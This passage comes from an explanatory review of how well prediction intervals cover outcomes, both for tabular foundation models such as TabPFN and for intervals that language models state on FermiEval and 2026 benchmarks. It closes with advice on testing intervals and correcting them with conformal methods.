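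### Why the studies differ

Zhao and colleagues used the interval between two predicted quantiles as the prediction region. Park and colleagues instead used the smallest set of values that holds 95% of the predicted probability, which can consist of several separate pieces. Such a set is more likely to include values whose probability the model has overestimated, so errors in the predicted distribution will tend to lower its coverage.

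These sets can be shorter than intervals when outcomes form two clusters, because they can leave out the gap between the clusters. In three artificial problems of this kind, the corrected sets were 15–56% shorter than intervals from conformalized quantile regression.

The data also differed. Park and colleagues chose three of their artificial problems after exploratory tests. In these problems, most errors are small but some come from a distribution 6 to 24 times as wide. TabPFN's intervals covered only 88–90% of outcomes there, which probably exaggerates the typical shortfall because of how the problems were chosen. The real datasets don't have this selection problem, but there are only three.

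The results do not necessarily conflict. Zhao and colleagues report the median coverage over 81 datasets, which can be close to the target even if coverage on many of them is not. They also found that TabPFNv3 undercovered before correction.

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, give evidence of the opposite fault. They compared TabPFNv2.5 with Gaussian processes on smooth mathematical functions with a little added noise, and split the interval score for 95% intervals into mean width and the penalty for misses. For calibrated intervals with normal errors, the penalty makes up 16% of the score. A much smaller share suggests that the intervals are too wide, and a much larger share suggests that they are too narrow.

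The table shows five tests with the lower noise level. Widths and penalties are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Function | Training cases | Gaussian process, width + penalty | Penalty share | TabPFNv2.5, width + penalty | Penalty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing weight | 100 | 0.050 + 0.023 | 32% | 0.164 + 0.004 | 2% |
| Buckling | 40 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 97% | 0.655 + 0.001 | 0.2% |
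| Ackley | 400 | 0.881 + 0.192 | 18% | 0.791 + 0.202 | 20% |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 25% | 0.467 + 0.033 | 7% |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.028 + 0.005 | 15% | 0.444 + 0.024 | 5% |

TabPFN's intervals appear too wide in four of these five tests. The Gaussian process did far better on the Griewank function, where its assumptions suited the data. But on the buckling problem, with only 40 training cases, the Gaussian process's intervals were much too narrow, and TabPFN scored better. The direction of TabPFN's error therefore depends on the data as well as the model version.

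Users should test the intervals on their own table, which is easier with a tabular foundation model than with most other models because it needs no retraining. They can divide the table into ten parts, predict each part from the other nine, and measure coverage over all the cases. If coverage is far from the nominal level, conformalized quantile regression is a sensible correction.

These tests concern single outcomes. Users who want to estimate an average outcome need a confidence interval instead. *TabCUQ* (Shi, Liu and Guo, 2026) drew 20 training sets of 100 mutations each and used TabPFN to estimate how one mutation changes a protein's stability. Six estimates were positive and 14 negative, so the apparent direction of the effect depended on which mutations were in the training set.

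On seven real tasks with small training sets, confidence intervals that allowed only for this random variation contained the reference value (obtained from models trained on much more data) 61–84% of the time. Adding an allowance for bias raised this to 97–100%.

### Intervals that language models state

A language model can give an interval without a table of past cases. The user asks for a range that should contain the answer with a given probability.

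In October 2025, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with a benchmark called FermiEval. Its questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and call for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole power of ten. The researchers asked the models for whole numbers L and U that made 10^L to 10^U a 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% interval, and let them reason briefly first.

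The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all small and inexpensive. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Three open models were also overconfident.

Asking for a higher nominal level hardly changed coverage. The table shows this for GPT-4o-mini, along with results from a second method. For this method, the researchers asked for a single whole number and read off the probability the model assigned to each possible number. They then collected the most probable numbers until their total probability exceeded the nominal level.

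| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The probabilities gave much better coverage, but it was still too low. Many commercial models don't expose enough of these probabilities for a user to apply the method.

### A possible explanation

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a language model infers a reasonable distribution for the answer but uses only a random slice of it each time. If the slice contains a share β of the total probability, a nominal 1 − α interval covers only

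β(1 − α).

With β = 0.65, nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99% give coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4%. This is close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved and would explain why its coverage stops rising. But coverage would also stay flat if the model gave intervals of about the same width at every requested level.

The theory suggests a remedy in which the user asks the same question many times, then takes the α/2 quantile of the lower limits and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper limits. If the theory is right, these quantiles converge to the correct limits, whatever the size of the slice. A 99% interval takes hundreds of answers to each question. Epstein and colleagues prove the result but report no experiment with it.

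Errors in the answer key may also explain some of the misses. The key lists 10^13 as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 1.2 × 10^11 square metres and a penny about 2.9 square centimetres, so the answer is closer to 4 × 10^14. A narrow interval around the correct number would count as a miss.

### Correcting the stated intervals

Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to correct the intervals and another 500 to test them. They used the method of conformalized quantile regression, which widened every interval by the same number of powers of ten on each side. Coverage then came close to the nominal level.

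The paper's abstract reports that the interval score fell by 54%. The 54% figure matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level, where the score fell from 238 to 109. The average over the three main models fell by 59%, from 293 to 119.

Even the corrected intervals may have been of little use at this level. Each power of ten between an answer and its interval adds 200 to the score. If 1% of answers fell outside their intervals, an average score of 119 means that the intervals spanned on average more than 59 powers of ten, or that the missed answers were on average at least 30 powers of ten outside their intervals. The benchmark includes answers from 10^−100 to 10^100, and a few extreme answers can widen every interval because all intervals get the same correction.

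### Results for 2026 language models

Newer models do better in some tests, but they are still overconfident. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), published in April, models searched for information and then gave 90% intervals for numerical forecasts. None reached the target:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 79.1%
- Grok 4: 76.4%
- GPT-5.4: 75.3%.

Even for the best of these models, the true value fell outside the prediction interval more than twice as often as it should have at the stated confidence level. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors.

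Results on other questions were much worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026) asked 11 models for 95% intervals for population statistics, such as the prevalence of health conditions. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning did not consistently help. In a preliminary experiment, web search worsened the predictions of models that were already accurate and slightly improved those of weaker ones. A conformal correction restored the intended coverage.

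An interval can also miss because it is in the wrong place. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted ranges for algorithms' performance. The ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' actual confidence intervals, yet the best model's ranges contained only 39.4% of the results. Randomly chosen ranges contained 36.5%, more than the ranges from seven of the eight models. Widening the models' ranges further would raise coverage but give the user little information.

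Some models do better when the user fixes the interval and asks for its probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess how long a person of a given sex and minimum age would live. The models also gave the probability that the guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official US life tables.

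Five reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated an average probability of 53.5%, and the true average was 54.2%. Six chat models stated 66.5%, against a true average of 52.8%. On average, the models were still overconfident about narrow intervals. For guesses that had to be right to within one year, the average stated probability over all the models was 34.2%, but the true average was 9.6%. The task also favoured the models, because life expectancy is well documented.

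The newest results here date from April 2026, so they do not show how well later models perform. A user can test a current model on questions from the intended subject with known answers. If the model's 90% intervals actually cover only 78% of the answers, the Kupiec test has about a 90% chance of detecting this with 100 independent questions. The user can then correct the intervals with the same questions, but needs different ones to test the corrected intervals. For quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, it is better to correct the logarithms of the limits, because a fixed correction to the limits themselves would be too large for small quantities and too small for large ones.

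The answers should have become known only after the model's training ended, and the model should not be able to look them up. Otherwise it may reproduce an answer instead of estimating it, and its intervals will look more reliable than they are on open questions.
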